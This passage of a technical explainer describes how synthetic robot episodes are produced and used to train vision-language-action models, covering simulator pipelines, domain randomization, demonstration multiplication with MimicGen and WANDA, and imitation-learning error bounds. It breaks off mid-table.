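# Synthetic trajectory data for training vision-language-action robot models

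## What a vision-language-action model learns from

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. Since Google DeepMind introduced RT-2 in July 2023, developers have generally followed its approach of starting with a vision-language model, a network that already relates pictures to text, and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Each recording, called an episode or trajectory, stores a single attempt at a task step by step. Real episodes are slow and expensive to record, so robotics groups now compute many of them instead. An episode counts as synthetic if its images, its actions or both were computed rather than recorded from a real robot. How well a synthetic episode can replace a real one depends on what a VLA learns from an episode.

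### Inputs and outputs

A policy is a function that chooses a robot's next action from what the robot observes, and a VLA is one kind of policy. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's data, writes a VLA as $a_t = \pi(o_t, l)$, where the policy $\pi$ turns the images $o_t$ and the instruction $l$ into an action $a_t$ at time $t$. Many VLAs also take in proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper.

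The action is a short list of numbers whose meaning varies between datasets. The numbers can describe the gripper's position and orientation or the angle of each joint, and they can give either an absolute target or the change since the previous step. The same number can therefore mean a position in one dataset and a movement in another, so anyone who combines the two has to convert them first.

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes one VLA, built for a robot with two arms. The model joins Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, to a 42-million-parameter network that produces the movements. At each call it receives three images of 224 by 224 pixels (one from above and one from each gripper) and 14 joint readings. It returns joint targets for the next 30 steps, or one second of motion at 30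 steps per second. Such a short run of future actions is called an action chunk.

### One episode, taken apart

For example, a robot arm with seven joints and a two-finger gripper might be told to "put the mug in the sink" at a kitchen counter. If the attempt lasts 20 seconds at 15 steps a second, the record has 300 steps.

| Field | Stored | In the mug episode |
|---|---|---|
| Images | every step | one frame from a camera over the counter and one from the wrist, 600 frames in all |
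| Instruction | once | "put the mug in the sink" |
| Proprioception | every step | seven joint angles and the gripper opening |
| Actions | every step | a target for each of those eight numbers, 2,400 in all |
| Waypoints | five times | above the mug (step 60), at the handle (90), clear of the counter (120), over the sink (225), down in the sink (270) |
| Safety label | steps 130 to 200 | a glass stands beside the path; keep the gripper 10 cm away from it |

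A waypoint is a position, often with an orientation, that the gripper should pass through. A safety annotation marks a hazard, a broken limit, a forbidden region or the safe response. A policy can train without either, and real datasets are incompletely annotated. In ABC-130K, the dataset that Allshire and colleagues released with their model, 1,552 of 3,553 hours have descriptions of the subtask being performed.

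At 224 by 224 pixels, the 600 frames hold about 90 million colour values, compared with 2,400 action numbers. The policy has to reproduce the action numbers, which a person can't check just by watching the video.

The record is also less tidy than the table suggests, because camera images and joint positions are not recorded at the same instants. ABC-130K stores its streams on independent clocks, and *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026), which reuses some of its episodes, had to resample them onto a common grid of 30 steps a second. If the mug episode's images lagged its actions by a fifth of a second, the policy would learn to close the gripper that long before it reached the handle.

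Synthetic episodes can lack a field. *RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adds actions to generated videos using an inverse dynamics model (IDM), a network that infers the actions leading from one image to a later one. The IDM doesn't infer joint readings, so *RoboCurate* fills the proprioception field with zeros.

### Imitation and its loss

Training a policy to reproduce recorded actions is called imitation learning. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes its simplest form, behavioural cloning. The network receives the robot's state and the camera images from one moment of a recording and predicts the next actions. An optimiser then adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The demonstrator who performs the recorded actions is a person here, but can also be a motion planner or another policy. With one-second chunks of 15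 actions, the mug episode yields 286 full training examples, one for each step with at least 15 actions left.

Many recent VLAs measure the gap with a flow-matching loss. Kim and colleagues use this version:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert v_\theta(a^{\tau},\tau \mid o_t, I, q_t)-(\epsilon-a)\bigr\rVert^2,\qquad a^{\tau}=(1-\tau)\,a+\tau\,\epsilon$$

Here $a$ is the recorded chunk that starts at step $t$, $o_t$ the images, $I$ the instruction and $q_t$ the proprioception. The noise $\epsilon$ is random and has the same size as the chunk, and $\tau$ is a random number that sets the mixture of the two, from the clean chunk at 0 to pure noise at 1. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture and is trained to predict $\epsilon - a$, the direction from the recorded actions to the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged ($\mathbb{E}$) over chunks, noise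 and mixing levels. On the robot, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards until a clean chunk remains, which took ten small steps in Allshire and colleagues' tests.

Starting from noise helps when demonstrators disagree. If half of them carried the mug to the left of the glass and half to the right, a network trained to predict a single route under squared error would learn the average, which runs through the glass. A flow-matching network can produce different routes from different noise. Two successive chunks can still conflict, with one heading left and the next right, so Allshire and colleagues condition each new chunk on the actions already under way.

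The loss measures how closely the model's actions match the recorded ones, regardless of whether the mug reached the sink. Kim and colleagues apply it to a pool of real and synthetic episodes, where a synthetic chunk with wrong actions affects the network as much as a real chunk with correct ones.

### Why real episodes are scarce

Language-model builders could take their training data from the internet. Potter notes that GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and robotics has no comparable public dataset. Developers usually collect robot data through teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control. Every hour of teleoperation occupies both a robot and a person. The operator often cannot feel what the gripper touches, and Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings is useful for training.

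Allshire and colleagues released ABC-130K in June 2026 and describe it as the largest open teleoperation dataset by hours. It contains 3,553 hours of data across 195 tasks, split into 134,806 episodes that average about 95 seconds each. Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 pool of data from many laboratories, has far more episodes. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists it at 2.4 million episodes from 22 kinds of robot, and AgiBot World Beta at a million episodes and 2,976 hours. Size is a poor guide to a dataset's usefulness, though. Allshire and colleagues call the quality of Open X-Embodiment uneven and its language and action metadata noisy. They developed their own models on 7,000 hours of internal data, about twice as much as they released.

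The much larger datasets of 2026 mostly record people rather than robots. RealOmni-Open, which *RxBrain* (2026) uses as training data, has over 13,000 hours recorded with a hand-held gripper. The startup Generalist says it trained its model GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of data, and that the data for the base model came from wearable devices on people. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims over a million hours of first-person human video. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that NVIDIA opened 100,000 hours of tracked human demonstrations in November, out of a million hours it holds internally.

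These recordings are an alternative to synthetic episodes, and there are reasonable arguments for using them. Generalist reports an average success rate of 99% on several tasks after about one hour of robot data for each, without large teleoperation or simulation datasets. O'Shei expects NVIDIA's release to help policies that must work across different robots more than another round of simulated episodes would. But Generalist chose the tasks and measured the success rate itself. And as O'Shei points out, video of a hand contains no joint torques or motor limits for any particular gripper, so someone still has to translate the motion to a robot.

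Developers make synthetic episodes in three ways. They can run a virtual robot in a physics simulator and record what it does. They can take a few human demonstrations and alter them, for instance by moving a mug and adjusting the recorded path to match. Or they can have a video model generate footage of a robot doing the task and infer the actions with an inverse dynamics model (IDM).

Simulation is attractive because it can produce a large volume of data. One project at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours in simulation, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That is more than all of ABC-130K. But most of the experts the newsletter's reporter interviewed were less hopeful about simulation than the project's co-supervisor.

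### Distribution shift

More hours of training data help only to the extent that they resemble the situations the robot will face in use. A mismatch between the two is called a distribution shift.

Simulated data can differ from real data in its observations and its physics, and together these differences make up the sim-to-real gap. A policy trained on images of a gleaming sink may fail to locate the edge of a real one that is stained and half in shadow. When the physics differ, the same action has a different result. If a simulated mug sticks to the fingertips slightly more than a real one does, the policy learns a loose grip and the real mug slides out. Wang and colleagues identify rendering artefacts and errors in contact and friction as persistent weaknesses of simulated data.

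The correct action can also shift, so that the same view and instruction call for a different movement. Suppose every mug in the training episodes was empty, and the demonstrator tipped each one sideways to fit it under the tap. If a new mug holds coffee that neither camera can see, the right action is to carry it upright. Synthetic data can cause a related problem when the recorded action was wrong from the start. An IDM can infer a movement that does not match the video, and Wang and colleagues warn that simulated grasps often come from rules of thumb that may not give a stable hold.

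Each kind of problem needs its own fix. Rendering the mug under many different lights widens the range of observations but leaves the friction wrong, and correcting the friction doesn't solve the problem with the coffee.

### How small errors compound

A policy's own actions also cause distribution shift, because they determine what it observes next. One poor action can lead to a view that no training episode contains, where the next action is more likely to be poor as well. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting bound on the loss grows with the square of the task's length.

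Suppose an episode has $T$ steps and the policy chooses a wrong action in a fraction $e$ of steps, measured on the states that the demonstrator visited. The policy stays on the demonstrator's path until its first mistake, so the chance that it leaves the path at some point is at most $eT$. After that, training puts no limit on its errors, and in the worst case all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$, are wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most $eT \times T = eT^2$.

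For the mug, let $e$ be 0.001, one wrong action in a thousand, with $T$ at 300. The chance of leaving the path is at most 0.3, the cost of leaving it is at most 300 steps, and the bound is 90 wrong steps. (If the first mistakes fall evenly over the episode, about half of it remains on average and the figure is nearer 45, which is still of the order of $eT^2$.)

DAgger (dataset aggregation), a 2011 algorithm, addresses the cause. The policy runs and reaches its own states, including bad ones. The demonstrator then supplies the right action for each of those states, the new pairs are added to the dataset, and the policy is trained again. After enough rounds, the error rate $e$ applies to the states the policy visits, and the expected number of wrong actions over the episode is about $eT$, or 0.3 instead of 90.

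The improvement holds only if the network can reach an error of 0.001 on this wider set of states and the arm can recover from a slip. Later labels don't help if the arm has already broken the mug, for example. Every new state also has to be labeled with the correct action. On a real robot this takes a person's time, whereas a planner inside a simulator can often supply the label on demand. Allshire and colleagues mention DAgger as the kind of further training that more complex skills need.

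Ninety is an upper bound because it assumes that the arm never recovers. In practice, a gripper 2 mm off the recorded path still has nearly the same view and will usually do nearly the right thing. Human operators also make mistakes and correct them while being recorded, so their data includes recoveries. A planner that executes every simulated reach perfectly produces no recoveries unless someone deliberately adds disturbances to the simulation.

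Counting actions as right or wrong also works poorly for a robot arm, because joint targets are continuous and every one of them is slightly off. It matters more whether small deviations die out or grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in 2025 that, in the worst case, a smooth policy that computes one fixed action from each state can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, not just quadratically, even when disturbances fade by themselves and the demonstrator moves smoothly. Their proof leaves room to avoid this growth, either with demonstrations that spread widely enough around the ideal path or with a less simple policy, such as one that commits to action chunks.

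Chunking helps because the policy does not react to its own small errors while a chunk runs, and so cannot amplify them. Follow-up theory from the same year shows that chunking avoids the exponential growth of errors in systems that settle without correction. Under the classic count, making fewer decisions may not help by itself. A 15-step chunk cuts the mug episode from 300 decisions to 20, but if a whole chunk is fifteen times as likely to contain a mistake as a single step, the result is still 20 × 0.015 × 300 = 90. The drawback of chunking is that the policy also cannot respond to outside changes while a chunk runs. If someone moves the mug just after a one-second chunk begins and the robot completes that chunk, the gripper closes where the mug used to be.

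## Generating episodes in a physics simulator

A program that controls a virtual robot can read the exact position of every object from the simulator. To produce the mug episode, someone can write a script that looks up the positions of the mug and the sink and computes a path between them. The simulator then calculates how the arm and the mug move under gravity and contact, which produces an episode without a person having to perform the task.

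*InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used such scripts to produce 630,000 episodes. The episodes total 7,433 hours, about twice as long as ABC-130K, and cover 70 tasks and four kinds of robot.

### From a mug and a sink to a stored episode

The pipeline first assembles a scene. For the mug task, it would load a robot (the seven-joint Franka arm appears in 23.3% of the episodes), one of 227 indoor rooms, and a mug from a library of 3,185 rigid objects. Each rigid object comes with its physical attributes and a set of computed grasp poses, meaning positions and orientations from which a gripper could hold it.

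The user then lists the skills that the task needs, in this case Pick and Place. The library has 18 skills, and each is a script that takes the state of the robot and the objects and returns waypoints. Pick would return the first three waypoints of the mug episode (above the mug, at the handle, clear of the counter) and Place the last two (over the sink, down in the sink). A grasp waypoint comes from a change of coordinates:

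$$T_{\text{grasp}} = T_{\text{mug}}\,G$$

Here $T_{\text{mug}}$ is the mug's position and orientation in the room, $G$ is the stored grasp relative to the mug, and $T_{\text{grasp}}$ is where the gripper must go. Suppose the mug stands 50 cm in front of the robot and 20 cm to its left, and the grasp on the handle is 6 cm from the mug's centre. If the handle points left, the gripper goes to 50 cm forward and 26 cm left. If the handle points away from the robot, it goes to 56 cm forward and 20 cm left. The same script works in both cases. According to Tian and colleagues, a user who changes the object, the room or even the robot only has to adjust the range of positions manually.

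Next, a motion planner called CuRobo computes the joint movements. A waypoint specifies only the gripper's pose, and a seven-joint arm can usually reach one pose with many combinations of joint angles. The planner searches for joint angles and a path that keep the arm from hitting anything, then interpolates between the waypoints. In the mug episode, it turns five waypoints into 300 sets of joint targets.

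The simulator executes those targets with gravity and contact switched on. A path that clears every obstacle can still fail if, for instance, the mug twists in the fingers or catches on the rim of the sink. The pipeline drops failed attempts and renders images only for the successful ones. This filtering has side effects on what a policy learns. The pipeline stores the images with the instruction, proprioception, actions and camera parameters in LeRobot, a standard format for robot data.

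### Why planning and rendering run separately

Traditional pipelines plan and render in a single stage, so they also render failed attempts. Tian and colleagues separated planning from rendering because planning fails more often as tasks get more complex. If a quarter of the attempts at the mug task succeed, a single-stage pipeline renders 2,400 images for every 600 it keeps.

Planning and rendering also suit different hardware. In this pipeline, planning runs mostly in sequence on an ordinary processor, while rendering runs in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). When one job has to wait for the other, one of the processors sits idle. With separate stages, the planner can work on the next episodes while the renderer draws the previous ones. Tian and colleagues report that this change and several smaller optimisations made the pipeline two to three times as fast.

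Rendering can be done later only because the script takes no images as input. A demonstrator that relied on camera images would need each frame rendered before it could choose the next action.

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025) used two simulators to build SynGrasp-1B, the dataset for *GraspVLA*. They checked in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, that the arm lifted the object, and rendered the images in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's simulator with ray-traced graphics. The dataset contains a billion frames of a single skill, grasping, with 10,680 objects from 240 categories.

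Deng and colleagues also changed the motion to make it easier to imitate. Scripts often pause the gripper at a waypoint just short of the object, and policies trained on these pauses tend to hesitate. A likely reason is that a single image of a stationary gripper doesn't show whether the pause has just begun or is about to end. They therefore planned the whole reach as one smooth movement, although this made planning fail more often.

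### Noise and retries

MolmoBot-Engine, the pipeline described in *MolmoB0T* (2026), disturbs its demonstrator so that the episodes include recoveries. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used it to generate MolmoBot-Data, the 5,704-hour simulation project that Understanding AI reported on. The dataset has 1.7 million episodes, and in almost nine out of ten, a Franka arm picks up or places an object.

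During each episode the engine adds random noise to the commanded movement of the gripper. The noise in position has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = 0.1\,\lVert \Delta x \rVert$$

where $\Delta x$ is the commanded displacement, and the engine caps the noise at 2 cm. A command to move 2 cm therefore gets noise of about 2 mm, and a command to hold still gets none. The arm drifts a little off the ideal path while the next waypoint stays where it was, so the rest of the movement has to correct the drift. The images and joint readings along the way include some that perfect execution would never produce.

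After a larger mistake, such as the mug falling or the fingers closing on nothing, the script returns to its first phase and tries again. The engine discards episodes that need more than three retries. In training, the researchers gave frames from retries three times the normal weight and frames from successful grasps twice the normal weight.

This provides some of the benefit of DAgger without human involvement. The mistakes come from the script, though, and a trained policy may make different ones.

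The engine also needs success criteria that a program can check. A pick succeeds if the object has risen at least 1 cm and only the robot is supporting it. Putting an object into a container succeeds if the container supports at least half of the object's weight and has moved no more than 10 cm and turned no more than 45 degrees. The combined success rate of the planner and demonstrator ranges from about 25% when a mobile robot opens drawers and cabinets to about 80% when the Franka arm picks up objects.

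### Domain randomization

The developer of a simulated kitchen doesn't know how the real one is lit, where its camera hangs or how slippery its mugs are. Domain randomization replaces each unknown value with a range and draws new values for every episode. If $\xi$ stands for all the settings of an episode and $p$ for the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss:

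$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta;\xi)\right]$$

If the ranges are wide enough, the policy should treat the real kitchen as one more variation. The method became known through work on robot hands. *COWBOY* (2026) credits OpenAI's Dactyl with using it to transfer the skill of turning objects in the fingers from simulation to a real hand, and notes that this early line of work covered only that one task.

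InternData-A1 and MolmoBot-Data use different ranges:

| Setting | InternData-A1 | MolmoBot-Data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera | moved by up to 5 cm, turned by up to 5° | moved by up to 2 cm, turned by up to 8° |
| Outside camera | moved by up to 5 cm, turned by up to 5° | placed on any side of the workspace, 20 to 80 cm away |
| Light | 174 environment maps with random colour temperature and intensity | random number, type, position, colour and intensity of lights |
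| Grasp | random choice among the 40 best candidates | best candidate that the arm can reach without a collision |

MolmoBot-Engine also varies friction, inertia and joint damping. It shifts the arm's starting angles by up to 0.175 radians (10 degrees) at the wrist and much less near the base, where the same turn moves the gripper further.

The camera ranges are large enough to make a policy miss if it has learned to reach for a fixed spot in the image. At a distance of one metre, turning a camera by 5 degrees shifts the view by about 9 cm, roughly the width of a mug. Because the camera pose is different in every episode, the policy has to learn where the target object is relative to other things in view, such as the gripper.

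Friction is harder to handle because it doesn't show in camera images and a scripted demonstrator doesn't adapt to it. Randomizing friction can still help by changing which episodes pass the success check. Suppose the simulator draws the friction coefficient uniformly between 0.3 and 0.9, and a loose grasp holds only above 0.6. Half of the loose grasps then fail and are dropped from the dataset, while the firm ones remain. If friction were fixed at 0.7, all the loose grasps would stay in the dataset.

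How much each kind of variety contributes is less clear. In The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*, Ranjay Krishna of Ai2 argues that greatly increasing the variety of environments, objects and cameras shrinks the sim-to-real gap. But in *MolmoB0T*, his colleagues trained picking policies on 50,000 episodes and found that changing only the number of environments had little effect on performance. Training on more episodes did help. Each environment contains several rooms, so even the smallest set may already have been varied enough.

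People also choose the ranges by hand, and randomization can't cover an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as coffee in the mug.

### Cost and throughput

Tian and colleagues put the cost of InternData-A1 at under $0.003 an episode, or less than $1,900 for the whole dataset. Eight RTX 4090 gaming GPUs produce 209.7 hours of robot data a day, so the full dataset takes about 35 days. MolmoBot-Data cost more, at $0.01 to $0.02 an episode, even though its episodes average 12 seconds, compared with about 42 in InternData-A1.

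| Dataset | Episodes | Tasks | Environments | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternData-A1 | 630,000 | 70 | 227 | about 6,800 |
| MolmoBot-Data | 1.7 million | 8 | 94,200 | about 6,500 |
| SynGrasp-1B | about 10 million | 1 | 1 | about 38,400 |

(The first and last GPU-hour figures follow from the reported hardware and running times.)

Most of the price difference comes from the price per GPU-hour, since both InternData-A1 and MolmoBot-Data needed roughly one GPU-hour for each hour of robot data. *MolmoB0T* assumes cloud prices for data-centre A100 GPUs, whereas Tian and colleagues' figure works out at about 0.28 dollars per GPU-hour. That is too little to include much of the labour of writing skills and preparing objects.

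*MolmoB0T* calculates that one GPU produces about 2.6 times as much usable data per hour as a person teleoperating a robot, assuming that resets and mistakes limit the person to 20 minutes of usable data per hour. The larger advantage of simulation is that renting many GPUs is much easier than finding as many robots and trained operators. Ai2 used 100 GPUs, enough to generate the entire dataset in under three days.

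The projects also used their computing to produce different kinds of variety. InternData-A1 has many more tasks, including 18 that chain at least three skills, while MolmoBot-Data has about 400 times as many environments. Task counts may not be comparable across projects, however, because Tian and colleagues count picking up a hundred different objects as one task, which others may count as many.

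### Scenes and tasks written by AI agents

People wrote the skills and defined the tasks in these pipelines. XLANG Lab's *RoboInF* (2026) automates those steps too. It builds a tabletop scene and proposes an instruction that suits the objects in it. It then assembles an executable success check from a set of more than 50 building blocks and writes a motion program, which it revises using simulator feedback. It runs the finished program under domain randomization and keeps the episodes that pass the check.

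One of the pipeline's instructions is "Place the two green staplers side by side". A check that measured only the distance between the staplers would also accept one balanced on top of the other. The same pipeline writes the task, the program and the check, so one error can affect all three. Passing the check is therefore weaker evidence of success than it sounds.

XLANG Lab says RoboInF has produced over a million successful episodes across more than 5,000 tasks. The lab had not published any quantitative results for policies when it released its preview in May 2026.

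Alibaba's Qwen team used an early version for its own VLA. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes 20 tabletop scenes with ten arrangements of objects each, 450 tasks, and 300 successful episodes per task. The team varied the lighting, the camera poses, the robot's starting position, and the stiffness and damping of the arm's controller, and drew on about 3,000 backgrounds and 1,000 table textures. This gives 135,000 full episodes. The reported total of 359,848 also includes subtask segments cut from them, such as picking up one drink during a task to group several.

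The Qwen team generated another 7.2 million trajectories with no images and no physics simulation. It combined six movement templates with six robot arms and made about 200,000 trajectories for each pair, over 14,000 hours in total. The part of the model that produces actions learns from these how an instruction relates to a movement before it sees any images. The data doesn't simulate slipping or collisions, so the hours aren't comparable with those of InternData-A1. All of the team's own synthetic data made up 3.7% of the training mixture.

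Russ Tedrake, a robotics professor at MIT, says in Tomorrow's World Today's *AI Agents Create 3D Virtual Worlds to Train Robots* that rich and varied simulation content remains a bottleneck. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes Tedrake, uses three AI agents to furnish a simulated room from a written description. The designer places objects, the critic scores the result, and the orchestrator decides whether to continue, stop or go back to an earlier version.

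Small objects usually start as a generated picture, which other models convert into a 3D shape. A vision-language model then estimates the object's mass and friction. Cabinets and appliances come from an existing library, because Pfaff and colleagues found that generators don't yet reliably produce working hinges and drawers. Finally, software pushes overlapping objects apart and lets everything settle under simulated gravity.

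The rooms average 71 objects, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier methods, and 95.6% of the objects stay in place once the physics is running. This clutter would make the mug task more realistic, since a real counter rarely holds only a mug. So far, however, Pfaff and colleagues have demonstrated the rooms only for testing policies, not for generating training episodes. An estimated friction value may also be wrong, which is another reason to randomize it.

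### Demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning

Some movements are hard to write as a list of waypoints. To flip a block by pushing on its edge, for example, the gripper has to respond to how the block slides and tips. Reinforcement learning can instead train a policy to demonstrate such movements. The policy tries many actions in the simulator and receives a reward when it succeeds, so nobody has to specify the movement.

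Ai2's *ToyBlocks*, a simulation framework released in November 2026, uses this method for tabletop blocks. *ToyBlocks brings controlled baselines to robot learning* (O'Shei, 2026) explains that policies first learn short skills such as pushing and flipping. A conventional planner then strings these skills together into longer demonstrations, at up to 24 times real-time speed on a single GPU. The framework runs in Isaac Lab, which NVIDIA describes in *Isaac Lab* (2025) as combining parallel physics on the GPU with photorealistic rendering. Parallel physics matters because reinforcement learning needs very many attempts.

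The skill policies learn from privileged state, meaning exact information from the simulator that a real robot's cameras couldn't provide. This makes learning much easier, since the policies don't have to work out the block's position from pixels. A VLA can then train on the resulting episodes using only the images and the instruction.

A demonstrator that knows more than the images show can cause problems. Some of the blocks have letters on them, and according to *ToyBlocks* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, a robot may have to turn a block over to find the letter it needs. A demonstrator with privileged state could go straight to the right block, and the images would not show why.

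*COWBOY* applies a similar idea to robots that move around a room. It trains specialist policies in simulation and distils them, together with whole-body motion generation, into a single policy that works from the robot's own sensors. The deployed robot needs no whole-body motion planner, which would be hard to rely on when the robot sees only part of the room.

### What simulators still model badly

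Most of these datasets use rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, because those are easiest to simulate. Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation. A dishcloth can fold in many ways, so a simulator might track 5,000 points on its surface, which takes 15,000 numbers, and must also model how the fabric stretches, bends and rubs against itself.

InternData-A1 includes cloth and liquids. Tian and colleagues scanned 20 real garments and simulated them with Vertex Block Descent, a method for deformable bodies. They modelled liquids as particles and drew a surface over them. But only four of the 70 tasks involve cloth or other soft objects, and only another four involve liquids. Pouring water can also look convincing in an image without having moved correctly. MolmoBot-Engine leaves out deformable objects, and XLANG Lab lists soft objects and liquids as future work. In SceneSmith,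 a tablecloth is a thin decorative surface that a robot couldn't fold.

Tight contact is hard to simulate even between rigid parts. Simulators often replace an object's true shape with a set of convex pieces, which have no dents or holes. If the pieces are too coarse, they fill in the opening of a mug's handle and block a finger that should pass through it. Simulators also advance time in small steps. A plug moving at 10 cm per second travels 0.2 mm in a two-millisecond step, which can be as much as the gap between the plug and its socket. Many simulators let bodies overlap slightly to keep the calculation stable. These approximations can determine whether a plug goes in, but they matter little when the arm lowers a mug into a sink with several centimetres to spare.

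Threading a needle is hard to simulate accurately because a flexible thread has to pass through a hole not much wider than itself. The success check can't catch the resulting errors because it relies on the same simulated physics. *MolmoB0T* suggests using simulation for interactions it models well and focusing real-robot collection on tasks that are difficult to simulate or script.

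## Multiplying human demonstrations

Fitting a gear onto a shaft or folding a lunch box is much easier to show than to script. Software can instead generate synthetic episodes from a few human demonstrations. It keeps the motion close to the object, where the person's skill matters most, and recomputes the rest for new layouts.

### Moving a motion with its object

The method goes back to *MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023), a data generator based on the observation that people pick up a mug in much the same way wherever it stands on the counter.

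MimicGen first cuts each demonstration into segments, each tied to one object. In the mug episode, it treats the gripper's motion as relative to the mug for the first 120 steps and relative to the sink for the remaining 180. A person lists the objects in order, and an automatic check finds the end of each segment, for example by detecting that the mug has left the counter.

To make a new episode, the simulator puts the mug somewhere else and MimicGen picks one of the recorded demonstrations. It then moves every gripper pose in the segment so that the gripper keeps its place relative to the mug. In the form that Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *DexMimicGen*, use, the calculation is

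$$T'_{\text{grip}} = T'_{\text{obj}}\;T_{\text{obj}}^{-1}\;T_{\text{grip}}$$

Here $T_{\text{obj}}$ and $T_{\text{grip}}$ are the recorded poses of the object and the gripper, and primes mark the new poses. The product $T_{\text{obj}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{grip}}$ is the gripper's pose relative to the mug. It serves the same purpose as the stored grasp $G$ in a scripted pipeline, except that a human demonstration provides one for every step.

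Suppose the recorded mug stood 50 cm in front of the robot and 20 cm to its left, with the handle pointing left and the gripper on the handle. The new mug stands 10 cm further right and is rotated a quarter turn clockwise (seen from above), so its handle points away from the robot.

| Gripper position | Forward (cm) | Left (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 50 | 26 |
| Relative to the old mug | 0 | 6 |
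| After the quarter turn | 6 | 0 |
| In the new scene | 56 | 10 |

The gripper also makes a quarter turn, so its fingers still close across the handle. Shifting the old path by 10 cm without turning it would leave the gripper 8.5 cm from the right spot.

The new segment rarely starts at the gripper's current position, so MimicGen joins the two with a straight-line move, which takes five steps in simulation. The arm then follows the poses without visual feedback, opening and closing the gripper as the person did, and MimicGen repeats the process for the sink. The simulator computes what happens to the mug, and MimicGen keeps the episode only if the task succeeds.

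Many of MimicGen's attempts to generate demonstrations fail, but policies trained on the successful ones can still perform well. In a mug-tidying task, MimicGen kept 29.5% of its attempts. A policy trained on 1,000 of these succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 12.7% for one trained on only the ten human demonstrations. In a gear-assembly task, MimicGen kept only 8.2% of its attempts, and the resulting policy succeeded 74.0% of the time.

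Mandlekar and colleagues turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 episodes across 18 tasks. In most cases, policies trained on 200 episodes generated from ten demonstrations performed about as well as policies trained on 200 human demonstrations. Increasing the number of generated episodes from 200 to 1,000 helped a lot, but a further increase to 5,000 added little. These were small policies, each trained for a single task, so the results may not carry over to a VLA.

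### Where the new path goes wrong

The formula does not account for the arm. If the gripper approached the handle from the left in the recording, then after the quarter turn it has to approach from the far side of the mug, which may be out of reach or require an awkward bend of the elbow.

MimicGen also doesn't check the straight-line joins for obstacles. If the glass is in the way, the arm can knock it over and still put the mug in the sink. MimicGen filters only on task success, so the episode goes into the dataset unless the success check covers the glass.

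A motion planner could route the arm around the glass, but the joining motion can lower a policy's success rate even when the arm hits nothing. On a real robot, Mandlekar and colleagues lengthened the joining motions to 50 steps for safety. Their policies then succeeded in 36% of trials at stacking cubes and 14% at loading a coffee machine, far below the simulated results. When they used the same long motions in simulation, stacking success fell from 99.3% to 68.7%. They suspect that a slow move through empty space gives the policy few visual cues to imitate. Switching to a policy that generates its actions from noise raised stacking success on the real robot to 76%.

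The restriction to one object per segment is harder to remove. Suppose the mug has to go between a plate and a bowl already in the sink. If the plate moves 5 cm and the bowl doesn't move, a path defined relative to either one may hit the other. Mandlekar and colleagues left such cases, including placing things on a cluttered shelf, to future work.

### Two arms and many fingers

MimicGen handles one arm at a time, in a fixed order. Two arms may work on different objects and finish at different times, so Jiang and colleagues split the demonstration separately for each arm and gave each arm its own queue of actions.

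Some segments still need both arms. When two hands lift a tray, the software has to move both paths by the same transform, or the hands would pull the tray apart. It also has to synchronize the arms by making the one that is ahead wait until both have the same number of steps left. For handovers, Jiang and colleagues sometimes replay the recorded motion without transforming it, because a shifted handover could be out of one arm's reach. When order matters, such as when one hand must pour a ball into a bowl before the other moves the bowl, the second arm waits for the first to finish.

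Fingers turn out to be the easy part. Their movement is relative to the hand, so the software copies the recorded finger joints unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues made 21,000 episodes from 60 demonstrations this way. They also built a simulated copy of a real can-sorting task, replayed real demonstrations in it, and generated more from them. The resulting policy sorted cans on a real humanoid robot with 90% success, compared with 0% for a policy trained on the human demonstrations alone. The 0% is better evidence of how little a policy can learn from a handful of demonstrations than of how generated episodes compare with an equal number of real ones.

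### Rebuilding a real scene from one recording

The can-sorting project needed a simulated copy of the scene. *Worlds in One Demo* (Guo, Li and Shi, 2026) describes WANDA, which builds its copy from the demonstration. A person teleoperates a two-armed mobile robot through the task once while its cameras record colour and depth, then marks the objects in the video and the stretches where the robot handles them.

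WANDA uses an image model to remove the robot and the objects from the frames. It then reconstructs the room from the edited frames as Gaussian splats, small coloured blobs that together look photorealistic from new angles. Separate software builds a 3D mesh of each object and tracks its pose through the recording. A vision-language model then suggests plausible places for the object, such as on another table.

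For each new layout, WANDA moves the handling segments along with the object, as MimicGen does, but uses a motion planner for the driving and reaching between those segments. It renders the robot and the objects over the splat background.

WANDA does not simulate physics in the rebuilt world. During a grasp, it replays the object's recorded motion along with the gripper's, so a mug never slips, even if the grasp would fail on a real mug. MimicGen's simulator would have detected some of those failures.

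A robot also stops in a slightly different place each time it drives to a table. To prepare the policy for this, WANDA shifts the object after the robot has arrived and replans the reach. It also starts reaches from many points behind the grasp, and moves the arm slightly off its usual posture before gradually returning it. Guo and colleagues call this Corrective State Expansion.

They fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on 263 to 740 generated episodes per task and ran ten real trials of each:

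| Task | WANDA | Without Corrective State Expansion |
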